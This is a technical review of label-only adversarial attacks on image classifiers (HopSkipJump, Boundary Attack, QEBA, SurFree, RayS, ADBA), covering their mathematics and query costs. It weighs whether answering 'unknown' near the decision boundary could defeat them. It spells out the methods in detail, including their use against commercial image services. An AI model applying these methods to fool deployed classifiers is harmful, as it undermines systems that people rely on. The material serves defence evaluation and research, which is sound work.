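# Label-only attacks near the decision boundary, and defences that answer "unknown"

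## Attacks that see only the label, and the proposal to answer "unknown"

A decision-based attack fools a machine-learning classifier using only the labels it returns for inputs the attacker submits. Such attacks are also called "label-only" or "hard-label", and most of the research concerns image classifiers. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced what has become one of the standard attacks of this kind, and noted that all such attacks depend on querying the model at inputs where a small change would alter the label. A model that answered "unknown" at those inputs might deprive the attacker of the information the attack needs.

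### How a classifier answers

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and outputs one probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one. The label is the class with the largest probability, and the model's confidence is that probability. If "cat" gets 0.70, "dog" 0.20 and "fox" 0.10, the label is "cat" and the confidence is 0.70.

If a picture labelled "cat" is changed little by little, at some point another class overtakes "cat". The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. Two classes tie for the highest probability there, so confidence on the boundary is at most one half, and with many classes it may be far lower. A defender can choose a confidence threshold and define the low-confidence region as all inputs below it. If the threshold is above one half, that region contains the whole boundary.

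An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels it "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixels. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder because the attacker must reach the region of the chosen class, even if another wrong class is nearer.

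Chen and colleagues use one quantity, S, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. For an untargeted attack, S is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the original class. For a targeted attack, it is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability among the other classes. The attack succeeds when S is above zero, and the boundary is the set of inputs where S equals zero. An attacker who sees only labels learns the sign of S at each query but not its size.

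### What the attacker sees

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels shifts the probabilities fastest. A score-based attacker sees only the probabilities, but can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how they change. A decision-based attacker sees only the label. If an image is well inside the "cat" region, a thousand slightly different versions of it will all be labelled "cat", and the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

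In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example against a substitute model and then submits it to the target. This often works because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes, but the attacker needs a good substitute and sometimes part of the training data.

Brendel and colleagues defined decision-based attacks as a separate category and introduced the Boundary Attack, the first that worked on large image networks. They also tested it on two commercial models from the company Clarifai, which recognised brands and celebrities. They argued that the category matters partly because deployed systems rarely give out probabilities, and partly because simple tricks stop the other kinds of attack. A defender can hide or flatten the gradient without making the model any more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide for testing defences,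 agrees that label-only attacks are much slower but harder to block by accident. This is because a service can stop publishing its probabilities without many customers noticing, but the label is what customers use the service for. Answering "unknown" is an unusual defence because it withholds the label itself, though only for some inputs.

### What counts as success

Distortion is the distance between the original image and the changed one. Researchers usually measure it as either Euclidean distance (l2) or the largest change to any single pixel (l-infinity). An l-infinity distortion of 8/255 means no pixel value has changed by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker tries to find the least distorted image that still gets the wrong label, within a query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker may submit.

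An attack's success rate means little without a distortion limit, since anyone can change a model's answer by ruining the picture. HopSkipJump's untargeted form starts by blending the original with more and more random noise until the label changes, and its targeted form starts from a different photograph that belongs to the target class. Without a limit, both starting images would already count as successes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore advises researchers to report the distortion, not the success rate, when an attack has no limit. It also recommends plotting success against the limit until the curve reaches 100%, to check that the attack works.

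Chen and colleagues reported results in both forms, using at most 25,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the median l2 distortion of their untargeted attack on one network was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. A distortion of 0.56 corresponds to an average change of less than 3 steps out of 255 per pixel. The query limit was realistic, since Google's image-recognition service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 25,000 queries would have taken about fourteen minutes.

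HopSkipJump's reported success rate varies widely with the test conditions. In the original paper, the untargeted attack succeeded on around 70% of CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the targeted version with the same number of queries and a limit of 0.03, and it succeeded on 8.7%. The networks also differed, so the targeted goal may not explain the whole gap. The targeted rate rose to 31.8% at 3,000 queries and 51.8% at 5,000. Yuan and colleagues' own attack, GuidedRay, reached 81.0% at 5,000. NIST's remark that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries thus understates how many queries targeted label-only attacks need.

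Defenders tend to report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack with a stated distortion limit and query budget. Chen and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the model's ordinary accuracy by one minus the attack's success rate. They used the HopSkipJump attack on a handwritten-digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The attack succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.3. Robust accuracy was 87.58%, which implies ordinary accuracy of about 98.4%.

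*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines the term as covering every possible change within the limit, which is the ideal. No one can try every change, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images that survive. Because a better attack may lower that count, a defence needs to be tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one reworked with knowledge of the defence.

### Declining to answer

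The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than adversarial examples. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave a machine for reading badly printed characters a "rejection channel". His rule rejects a character when the probability of the most likely reading falls below a constant, and he showed that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. The constant depends on the penalty for each outcome. If the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for a rejection and 10 for an error, the constant is (10 − 1)/(10 − 0), or 0.9. Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the rule with its proof.

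The simplest modern version replaces Chow's probability with a neural network's confidence, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats it as the traditional baseline. It works well only if the model is close to calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. Other designs train the model from the start to give the extra answer. Authors call this answer a reject option, abstention, a null class or an unknown class. Coverage is the share of inputs that still get a named class.

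Chow's proof assumes that the designer knows the statistics of the noise. A designer can measure them for smudged ink, but an attacker chooses the noise and may choose it so that the model is confidently wrong. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with PGD, a white-box method that follows the gradient while keeping the distortion within a set limit. Accuracy dropped from 95.36% to 0.22%. They then let the network refuse low-confidence inputs, with the threshold set so that it refused at most 5% of the images it classified correctly. Accuracy on the attacked images it accepted was 0.18%, so the threshold didn't help. Because PGD uses gradients, this result doesn't show how an attacker with only labels would fare.

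There is another reason to doubt that low confidence is a good sign of an attack. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. They list adversarial examples under novelty, but a confidence threshold mainly addresses ambiguity. In the HopSkipJump paper's suggestion, the threshold is also meant to disrupt the search for an adversarial example, whether or not it would detect the example once found.

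### The conjecture

Chen and colleagues make the suggestion in two sentences of their discussion section. They write that all existing decision-based algorithms, including their own, are limited by the need to evaluate the model near the boundary. They add that such attacks "may not work effectively" if the defender limits queries there or widens the boundary by adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs.

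The paper did not test this conjecture, and none of the models it attacked had an unknown class. It tested HopSkipJump against several other defences on handwritten digits. One was defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities and in doing so hides the gradient. The attack succeeded against it on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.3. The passage about answering "unknown" doesn't give a threshold or specify whether turning "cat" into "unknown" counts as a successful attack. It is about the limits of an attack, and it suggests that future work might overcome these limits by combining HopSkipJump with transfer attacks.

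The most direct reading of the two sentences is that an unknown class blocks the search, because the change of label that guides the attacker disappears where the attack needs it. The opposing view is that an extra answer only moves the boundary. "Cat" now borders on "unknown", and "unknown" borders on "dog", so the attacker can search along one of those edges instead. Brendel and colleagues had already observed that the Boundary Attack can use almost any success criterion, including a confidence threshold, if the attacker can find a starting point that meets it.

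An alternative to answering "unknown" is to keep naming classes but randomize the answers in the low-confidence region. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect when they attacked a classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of the input. HopSkipJump became unstable because its search could no longer locate the boundary precisely, so they had to loosen the search's tolerance. It still succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries, again at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. The remaining option is to leave the answers unchanged and monitor the queries. An attack sends thousands of nearly identical images, and Chen and colleagues noted that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud.

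## Why HopSkipJump has to query near the boundary

HopSkipJump estimates which way to push an image by adding tiny random changes and checking which ones alter the label. When an image has thousands of pixel values, almost none of these changes alter the label unless the image is extremely close to the decision boundary. An attacker who gets the same label every time can't tell which way to push the image, so the attack makes most of its queries on inputs right next to the boundary.

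### One bit per query

Write x₀ for the original image and S(x) for the value of S at image x, which in an untargeted attack is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the original one. The attacker sees only its sign:

φ(x) = +1 if S(x) > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The function φ equals +1 when an image fools the model in the way the attacker wants. The attacker is looking for the closest such image to x₀.

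If the attacker could see S, this would be an ordinary search. In the earlier example, with "cat" at 0.70 and "dog" at 0.20, S is −0.50. A small change that moves the two probabilities to 0.69 and 0.21 raises S to −0.48, so the attacker would know to continue in that direction. But the attacker sees only φ, which is −1 before and after the change. Since φ changes only at the boundary, the attacker needs nearby images that get different answers to find out which way the boundary runs.

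### One iteration of the attack

Each iteration starts from an image x̃ that already has a wrong label, however distorted. The attack first moves x̃ back towards the original image x₀ until it reaches the boundary. It searches the blends αx₀ + (1 − α)x̃, which form a straight line from x̃ at α = 0 to x₀ at α = 1. The attack queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label still changes, and repeats. When the remaining interval of α is no longer than a threshold θ, the attack stops and keeps the image at the wrongly labelled end, called x.

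Next comes the estimate of the gradient direction. The attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length one and with every direction equally likely. It then queries the images x + δu, where δ is a small radius, and computes

g = (1/B) × the sum of φ(x + δu_b) u_b over all B directions.

HopSkipJump averages random directions, adding those that keep the wrong label and subtracting those that restore the right one, so the average tends to point into the region of wrong labels. The older Boundary Attack also tries random changes, but it discards those that restore the right label. Chen and colleagues attribute much of HopSkipJump's gain in efficiency to using those answers too.

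The attack then jumps from x along g. At iteration t, it first tries a jump length equal to the current distance to the original divided by √t. If the resulting image no longer has a wrong label, the attack halves the jump length until it does. That image becomes the next x̃, and another binary search brings it back to the boundary.

Jumping away from the original helps the attacker get closer to it. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the original is at (0, 0), and the label is wrong wherever the second value exceeds 1. The nearest boundary point is (0, 1), at distance 1 from the original. An attacker starts on the boundary at (2, 1), at distance 2.24. The gradient points straight up, so the first jump goes to (2, 3.24). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (0.62, 1), which reduces the distance to 1.18. A second iteration reduces it to 1.06.

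The l-infinity version of the attack differs in two ways. It uses only the sign of each coordinate of g, and it clips every pixel value to within a certain range of the original instead of blending.

### The estimate at the boundary

The central result in the HopSkipJump paper, its Theorem 2, is about the direction of g when x is exactly on the boundary. Let ∇S(x) be the true gradient of S and d the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a standard ImageNet photograph. Let L be a limit on how fast the gradient changes from one place to another, so that a large L allows a sharply curved boundary. The theorem gives a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the average estimate E[g] and the true gradient:

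cos(E[g], ∇S(x)) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²).

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. The bound approaches 1 as δ shrinks to zero.

The proof divides the random directions into three groups. Directions that lean clearly towards the gradient always give +1, and those that lean clearly away always give −1. The third group is a thin band of directions almost perpendicular to the gradient, where the answer may depend on the curvature of the boundary. Without this band, the sideways parts of the directions would cancel out and the average would lie exactly along the gradient. The band can shift the average by at most three times the probability of drawing a direction inside it, and a smaller δ makes the band thinner.

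The bound contains the factor d² because random directions concentrate in that band when an image has many pixel values. To compensate, Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance between x̃ and the original divided by d, which cancels d out of the bound.

Theorem 2 describes the average over infinitely many batches of random directions, but an attacker has to act on one batch. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same estimate for a finite number of queries. For very small δ, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is √(B/d) times a constant between 2/π and 1. With 100 queries on an ImageNet photograph, this is about 0.02, so the two directions are typically about 89 degrees apart. The same formula gives between 0.11 and 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 image, which helps explain why small images take fewer queries. Even a cosine of 0.02 is useful, because a step that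 points slightly the right way still brings the image slightly closer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, tightened the constant in Theorem 2 from 9/8 to 1/2. They also proved a bound that holds with high probability for a single batch, with an additional error term that shrinks as the batch grows.

### Why the estimate fails away from the boundary

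Now let x be a short distance h inside the region of wrong labels. If δ is small enough to ignore curvature, a step of length δ in a random direction u restores the right label only when u's component along the gradient is below −h/δ. If h is one tenth of δ, u has to point only about 6 degrees past perpendicular to the gradient, towards the right label. If an image consisted of just two pixel values, 47% of directions would qualify.

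With 3,072 pixel values, almost no random directions have a component as large as 0.1 along a given axis. The squares of a unit direction's components add up to one, so each component is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.018, less than a fifth of 0.1. This is an example of concentration of measure. On a sphere in many dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole.

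Chen and colleagues put this into their analysis as an inequality. The probability that a random direction changes the label is at most

(2/c) × exp(−c²/2), where c = √(d − 2) × S(x) / (δ‖∇S(x)‖).

Close to the boundary, S(x)/‖∇S(x)‖ is approximately the distance h, so c is roughly √d times h/δ. In the CIFAR-10 example, c is √3,070 × 0.1, or about 5.5, and the bound is 0.000008%. If an attacker tried batches of 100 directions from this point, fewer than one batch in 100,000 would include a different label. At half the distance, the bound rises to 1.6%. For an ImageNet photograph one tenth of δ from the boundary, c is about 39 and the probability is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

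If all B answers are the same, the formula for g just averages B random directions, and the result is another random direction. The attack in fact uses a corrected formula, which makes the failure easier to see. It first computes the average answer, φ̄, and subtracts it from every answer:

ĝ = 1/(B − 1) × the sum of (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b over all B directions.

When all the answers are identical, every term is zero and so is ĝ.

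The correction is meant for milder cases, where x is slightly off the boundary and one answer is more common than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are +1 and 10 are −1, so the average is 0.8. Subtracting this average gives each common answer a weight of 0.2 and each rare one a weight of −1.8. The expected estimate stays the same, but its variance falls by almost two thirds. The paper's Theorem 3 shows that the correction reduces the variance whenever the answers are uneven enough for the batch size.

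The same inequality determines how precise the binary search has to be. For l2 distortion, Chen and colleagues set θ to d^(−3/2), which leaves x within δ/√d of the boundary and keeps c at about 1 or less. A single component of a random direction roughly follows a normal distribution, so at least about 16% of the directions should still change the label.

An attacker who is too far from the boundary could try a larger δ, because the ratio of h to δ is what matters. But a larger radius brings back the error from curvature that Theorem 2 describes. Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off on a CIFAR-10 network by comparing the estimate with the model's true gradient at several stages of the attack. They varied δ from a hundredth to a hundred times their recommended value, which gave the highest cosine similarity on average. Subtracting the average answer helped most when δ was badly chosen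 and the answers were very uneven.

### Where the queries go

For an ImageNet photograph and l2 distortion, θ is 150,528^(−3/2), or about 0.000000017. A binary search must halve the line 26 times to get below that. The l-infinity version uses a smaller threshold, d^(−2), where d is the number of pixel values, and needs 35 halvings. Chen and colleagues chose these settings so that the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of d.

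Estimating the gradient takes many more queries than the binary searches. The attack uses 100√t queries for it in iteration t, so the batch grows from 100 in the first iteration to 200 in the fourth and 500 in the twenty-fifth. A budget of 1,000 queries allows about five iterations, with about 838 queries used for gradient estimates and 130 for binary searches. A budget of 25,000 queries allows about 49 iterations, with about 95% of the queries used for gradient estimates. Li and colleagues also report that gradient estimation uses most of the queries, and they designed their own attack to use fewer queries for it.

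All the queries for one gradient estimate lie at distance δ from a single boundary point. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the median distance from the original image was 9.75, which gives a δ of about 0.00006. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, a change of this size alters each by about 1/23,000 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Rounding the images to whole steps would erase nearly all of the differences between them. At these settings, the attack therefore needs a model that accepts much finer pixel values than an ordinary image file stores.

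The binary searches also end near the boundary. Their first few queries can be far from it, but each halving brings the next query closer. Only the jumps are designed to leave the boundary, and they usually take a few queries per iteration. So the great majority of the 1,000 queries in a small attack are in five tiny clusters, each around one boundary point.

### How efficient the attack is

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with earlier label-only attacks on 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of three collections of small images and 100 from ImageNet. In targeted attacks, every method had the same target class and starting photograph. The main methods it was compared with were the Boundary Attack and Opt, which looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image.

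The table gives the median l2 distortion for two of the networks, both of a common type called ResNet. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and lower distortion is better for the attacker.

| Data and goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 2.53 |
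| | 20,000 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump had the lowest median in every setting the paper tabulates, but the size of its lead varied. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, its median was only about 15% below the best competing attack's after 1,000 queries and 73% below after 20,000. With an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 to match the success rate that HopSkipJump reached with 1,000. The lead almost disappeared in untargeted attacks on handwritten digits, where the medians after 20,000 queries were 1.48 for HopSkipJump and 1.50 for the Boundary Attack.

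On ImageNet, a distortion of 0.84 changes each pixel value by an average of about half a step out of 255. The targeted attack was still at 10.95, or about 7 steps, after the same 20,000 queries, and it hadn't converged by 25,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the harder goal and to the starting point. Starting from a random photograph of the target class may lead the search to a part of the boundary that is closer to the original than the boundary around it, but far from the closest point overall.

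C&W, a standard white-box attack named after Carlini and Wagner, reached an average l2 distortion of 0.33 in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to get comparable results without access to the model's internals. On ImageNet, its untargeted version took 10,000 to 15,000 queries to match C&W's targeted results, and its targeted version did not match them within 25,000.

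These results date from 2019, and both the attacks and the networks have changed since. Zhang and colleagues ran HopSkipJump with 2,000 queries in a targeted setting, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to ImageNet size. It succeeded on 26% of the images within a limit on the mean squared change that corresponds to about 6 steps out of 255, while their own attack succeeded on 94%. Their attack uses the same kind of gradient estimate but draws its random changes from a smaller set of smooth patterns, so it wastes fewer queries on directions that barely affect the model's output. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a label-only attack that needs fewer queries than 13 earlier ones.

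The type of network may also matter more than it seemed to in 2019, when Chen and colleagues found little difference between the two they compared, ResNet and DenseNet. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on ImageNet ended with an average l2 distortion of 5.6 against one vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and 10.6 against another.

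### What the mathematics proves

The argument that HopSkipJump itself must query near the boundary is strong. Theorem 2 shows that its estimate points in the right direction at the boundary when δ is small, and the concentration inequality shows that queries elsewhere provide almost no information for the estimate. Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantee to points close to the boundary, but their bound on the cosine weakens as the distance grows relative to δ, and eventually it guarantees nothing. This doesn't prove that the estimate fails far from the boundary, so that claim rests on the concentration inequality. The inequality ignores curvature, which is reasonable at the tiny radius the attack uses.

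It is less certain that the attack as a whole finds the closest adversarial example. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that the jumps and returns converge to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The closest boundary point has this property, but other points may have it too. The theorem also assumes two classes and access to the true gradient, which a label-only attacker lacks. It covers jumps that shrink as t^(−q) relative to the distance from the original, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, but the attack uses q = 1/2. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, q = 1/2 still did better than constant jumps or the other rates tested.

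In practice, the attack also works on models without the smooth boundary that its proofs assume. Chen and colleagues tried it on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which received handwritten digits with every pixel turned fully black or fully white. This model has no gradient, and its boundary is not smooth. With the threshold between black and white at 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an l2 distortion of 3 after 1,000 queries. A threshold of 0.5 made the model harder to fool, and the attack needed 3,000 queries to bring the median distortion down to 3. The attack does need label changes that are close together, but a defender can't count on a rough boundary to stop it.

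None of this proves that every label-only attack has to query near the boundary. Chen and colleagues wrote that all existing decision-based algorithms share this limitation, but they were describing the attacks known in 2019. Xu and colleagues give a more general reason: a label typically changes only when an input moves across or near the boundary, so label-only attacks must search there. This explains well how much a query can reveal, but it does not rule out an attacker who uses knowledge from elsewhere. A transfer attack, for example, can do all its searching on a substitute model.

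For a model whose probabilities change continuously, the least distorted image with a wrong label is always on the boundary, so an attacker who wants the smallest possible distortion has to end up there. An attacker who only needs to stay within a distortion limit can use an image farther from the boundary, even one well inside the wrong region if the limit is generous.

Sign-based estimates can also be made further from the boundary if the perturbations are larger. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) analyses an estimate much like HopSkipJump's, made from an arbitrary point inside a class. The attack tries to reconstruct what a typical member of the class looks like, so it moves away from the boundary and towards the middle of the class. The proof adapts the argument behind Theorem 2 to bound the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. Some of the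 perturbed samples must still get a different label for the estimate to carry information.

The closest result to a general limit concerns how many queries an attacker needs. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task and the training method but not the training data. The attacker may ask a certain number of yes-or-no questions and must then commit to a rule for changing any input. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the model could cause.

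Their argument is that training could have produced many different classifiers. If no single rule succeeds against more than a small fraction of them, the attacker has to find out which kind of classifier it faces, and each answer can at best halve the possibilities. If the best rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least about 20 queries. For one artificial task with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, they prove that the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

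Głuch and Urbanke remark that, intuitively, a successful attack requires approximate knowledge of the boundary, but their theorem limits only the number of queries, not where the attacker places them. They also point out that if training involves no randomness, an attacker who knew the training data could reproduce the model and attack it without any queries.

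## Whether other label-only attacks can avoid the boundary

HopSkipJump has to query near the boundary because of how it estimates the gradient. Some other label-only attacks don't estimate the gradient. The main alternatives still need test images on both sides of the boundary, but they vary greatly in how close those images have to be. On an ImageNet photograph, HopSkipJump's random changes are about 1/150,000 of the current distance to the original, while an attack that relies on geometry can test images half the current distance away. Knowledge from another model can also replace many of the queries.

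### What makes a query informative

Suppose an attacker thinks that a certain image has probability p of getting a wrong label. The expected information in the answer, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a query has two possible answers and the attacker gives one of them probability p, the answer provides on average one bit of information when p is one half, 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and none when the attacker is already certain of the answer.

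In this argument, "doubt" means the attacker's uncertainty about which label the model will return, however confident the model is. Suppose the attacker has an original image labelled "cat" and a photograph labelled "dog", and queries the image halfway between them. Even if the model labels it "dog" with 99% confidence, the attacker could not have known that beforehand, and the answer halves the stretch of the line where the boundary can be. After ten such queries, the stretch is about a thousandth of the line. If the line crosses the boundary only once, the attacker can now predict the label everywhere outside that stretch. So as the attacker learns where the boundary is, the queries that are still informative are closer to it.

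Chen and Gu (2020) make a stronger claim in *RayS*, that a label-only attacker can "only find informative clues around the decision boundary". This is true late in an attack, but early queries can be informative far from the boundary. An unknown class responds to the model's confidence, so it would not intercept an informative query that the model answers confidently.

### Attacks that follow the boundary

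The Boundary Attack moves randomly along the boundary. It starts from an image with a wrong label and tries a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image the same. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and queries again. Brendel and colleagues adjust the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, a random sideways step is about equally likely to land on either side. Each answer also carries the most information when the success rate is one half.

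Every query is thus within a step or two of an image close to the boundary. The steps towards the original shrink as the attack proceeds, and the attack has converged when their size reaches zero. The results are accurate. On an ImageNet network, the median squared distortion per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for C&W and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, both white-box attacks. But the attack needs many queries, around a million per image according to Maho, Furon and Le Merrer in *SurFree*.

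QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's procedure but draws the random changes from a smaller set of patterns. Li and colleagues tried smooth patterns enlarged from small random images, patterns made of low frequencies, and patterns extracted from the gradients of five other networks. Each set had 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the 150,528 in the photograph. The expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is √(B/n) × ρ times a constant between 2/π and 1, where B is the number of queries, n is the number of dimensions in the set, and ρ is the share of the true gradient's length that lies within the set.

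A randomly chosen set gains nothing, because ρ falls as fast as √(1/n) rises. But gradients of image classifiers tend to be smooth, and Li and colleagues found that ρ could reach 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. The formula then gives twice the cosine of the full space, or about 0.04 instead of 0.02 with 100 queries. They state about 0.06, which is more than their formula gives.

Li and colleagues compared QEBA with HopSkipJump in targeted attacks on the same network and the same 50 pairs of images. Within a mean squared change of 0.001 (about 8 steps out of 255), HopSkipJump succeeded on 16% of pairs after 5,000 queries, and the three versions of QEBA succeeded on 36% to 42%. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 84% and the QEBA versions on 96% to 98%. The QEBA version that used other networks' gradients did no better than the one that used simple smooth patterns.

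QEBA uses fewer queries than HopSkipJump, but they stay close to the boundary because its random changes are just as small. Such small changes caused trouble with commercial services, which round pixel values to whole steps. Li and colleagues therefore rounded each image themselves and estimated the gradient from the changes that remained. On one pair of faces submitted to Face++, HopSkipJump reduced the mean squared change only from 0.0152 to 0.0144 over more than 6,000 queries, while the low-frequency version of QEBA reduced it from 0.0168 to 0.0026.

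These methods are older than research on adversarial examples. Maho and colleagues point out that people trying to remove hidden watermarks from images faced the same problem, with only a detector's yes-or-no answers to guide them. From 1997 onwards, watermarking researchers developed binary search for the boundary, gradient estimation at a boundary point and the use of fewer dimensions.

### Larger steps without a gradient

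SurFree uses no queries to estimate a gradient. It starts from a boundary image at distance d from the original and picks a random direction at right angles to the line between them. It swings the boundary image around the original by an angle θ in that direction and shortens the distance to d × cos θ. If the boundary is flat, no other angle gives a better chance of keeping the wrong label for the same reduction in distance.

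With d = 10 and θ = 30 degrees, the test image is 8.66 from the original and 5 from the boundary image where the step began. HopSkipJump's random changes at the same stage would be about 0.00007 long. SurFree tries 30, 20 and 10 degrees on both sides, using up to six queries. If the image at one of these angles still gets the wrong label, a binary search of up to ten queries finds the angle at which the label changes, and the next iteration starts from there. If all six fail, SurFree drops the direction and reduces its largest angle by 2%.

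The first queries of an iteration can therefore be well away from the boundary. They are informative because the attacker doesn't know which way the boundary tilts in the new direction. But every successful iteration of SurFree ends with a search that moves closer and closer to the boundary, and the attacker could not measure progress without it.

Maho and colleagues attacked 350 ImageNet photographs on one network and gave every attack the same starting image. Within an l2 distortion of 10, SurFree succeeded on 44% of the photographs after 500 queries, QEBA on 32% and HopSkipJump on 13%. After 2,000 queries the rates were 73%, 69% and 40%. QEBA overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 its mean distortion was 2.09, against 2.72 for SurFree. Large trial steps are more efficient when queries are scarce, but an attacker with thousands of queries gets closer to the original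 by estimating gradients at the boundary.

### Comparing directions without locating the boundary

RayS is designed for l-infinity limits. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount r, called the radius, so a direction is a pattern of ups and downs. The attacker looks for the pattern that changes the label at the smallest radius. RayS begins with every value going up, then reverses one half of the image, then the other, then each quarter, then smaller and smaller blocks.

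Most reversals make the pattern worse, and Chen and Gu found a way to reject those with a single query. They test the new pattern at the smallest radius that has worked so far and discard it if the label is right. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the new, smaller radius, which takes about ten queries for a precision of 0.001.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) removed most of that binary search in *ADBA*. Their attack creates two new patterns at a time by reversing two neighbouring blocks, and only has to determine which pattern is better. If only one of them changes the label at a given trial radius, that one is better.

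Suppose the best radius so far is 0.40, and the two new patterns start to change the label at 0.28 and 0.24. The attacker knows neither number. At 0.40 both patterns change the label, so the trial radius is too large to separate them. The attacker halves it to 0.20, where neither pattern changes the label, and then tries the midpoint, 0.30, where both do. At 0.25 only the second pattern changes the label, so after eight queries it becomes the new best pattern, with 0.25 as its radius. The attacker doesn't need to find its exact radius, 0.24. If neither pattern had changed the label at 0.40, the attacker would have discarded both after two queries.

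A comparison like this needs much less precision than a gradient estimate. In the final trial, the first pattern was 0.03 short of the boundary and the second 0.01 past it, or about 8 and 3 steps out of 255 for every pixel value. These differences are large enough to remain after rounding. But the attack can rank the patterns only if the two answers differ, so one test image has to be on each side of the boundary. As the blocks get smaller, the two patterns become more alike and the trial radius usually has to fall in a narrower gap. The attack stops comparing when the range left to search is below 0.002, or about half a step.

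Wang and colleagues also worked out the best trial radius. If each of the two patterns has probability a of changing the label at that radius, independently of the other, the trial separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This is highest, at one half, when a is one half. As with the Boundary Attack, the most useful query is equally likely to change the label or leave it unchanged, so the attacker should choose the median of the radii at which patterns typically change the label. Separating a pair then takes two trials, or four queries, on average. The radii are not really independent, but in tests on six ImageNet networks the version that uses the median, ADBA-md, averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round.

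In those tests, each attack was limited to 10,000 queries per image and an l-infinity distance of 0.05. RayS and ADBA-md both succeeded on more than 98% of images for every network. Depending on the network, successful attacks took a median of 295 to 721 queries with RayS and 115 to 273 with ADBA-md.

### Starting closer to the boundary

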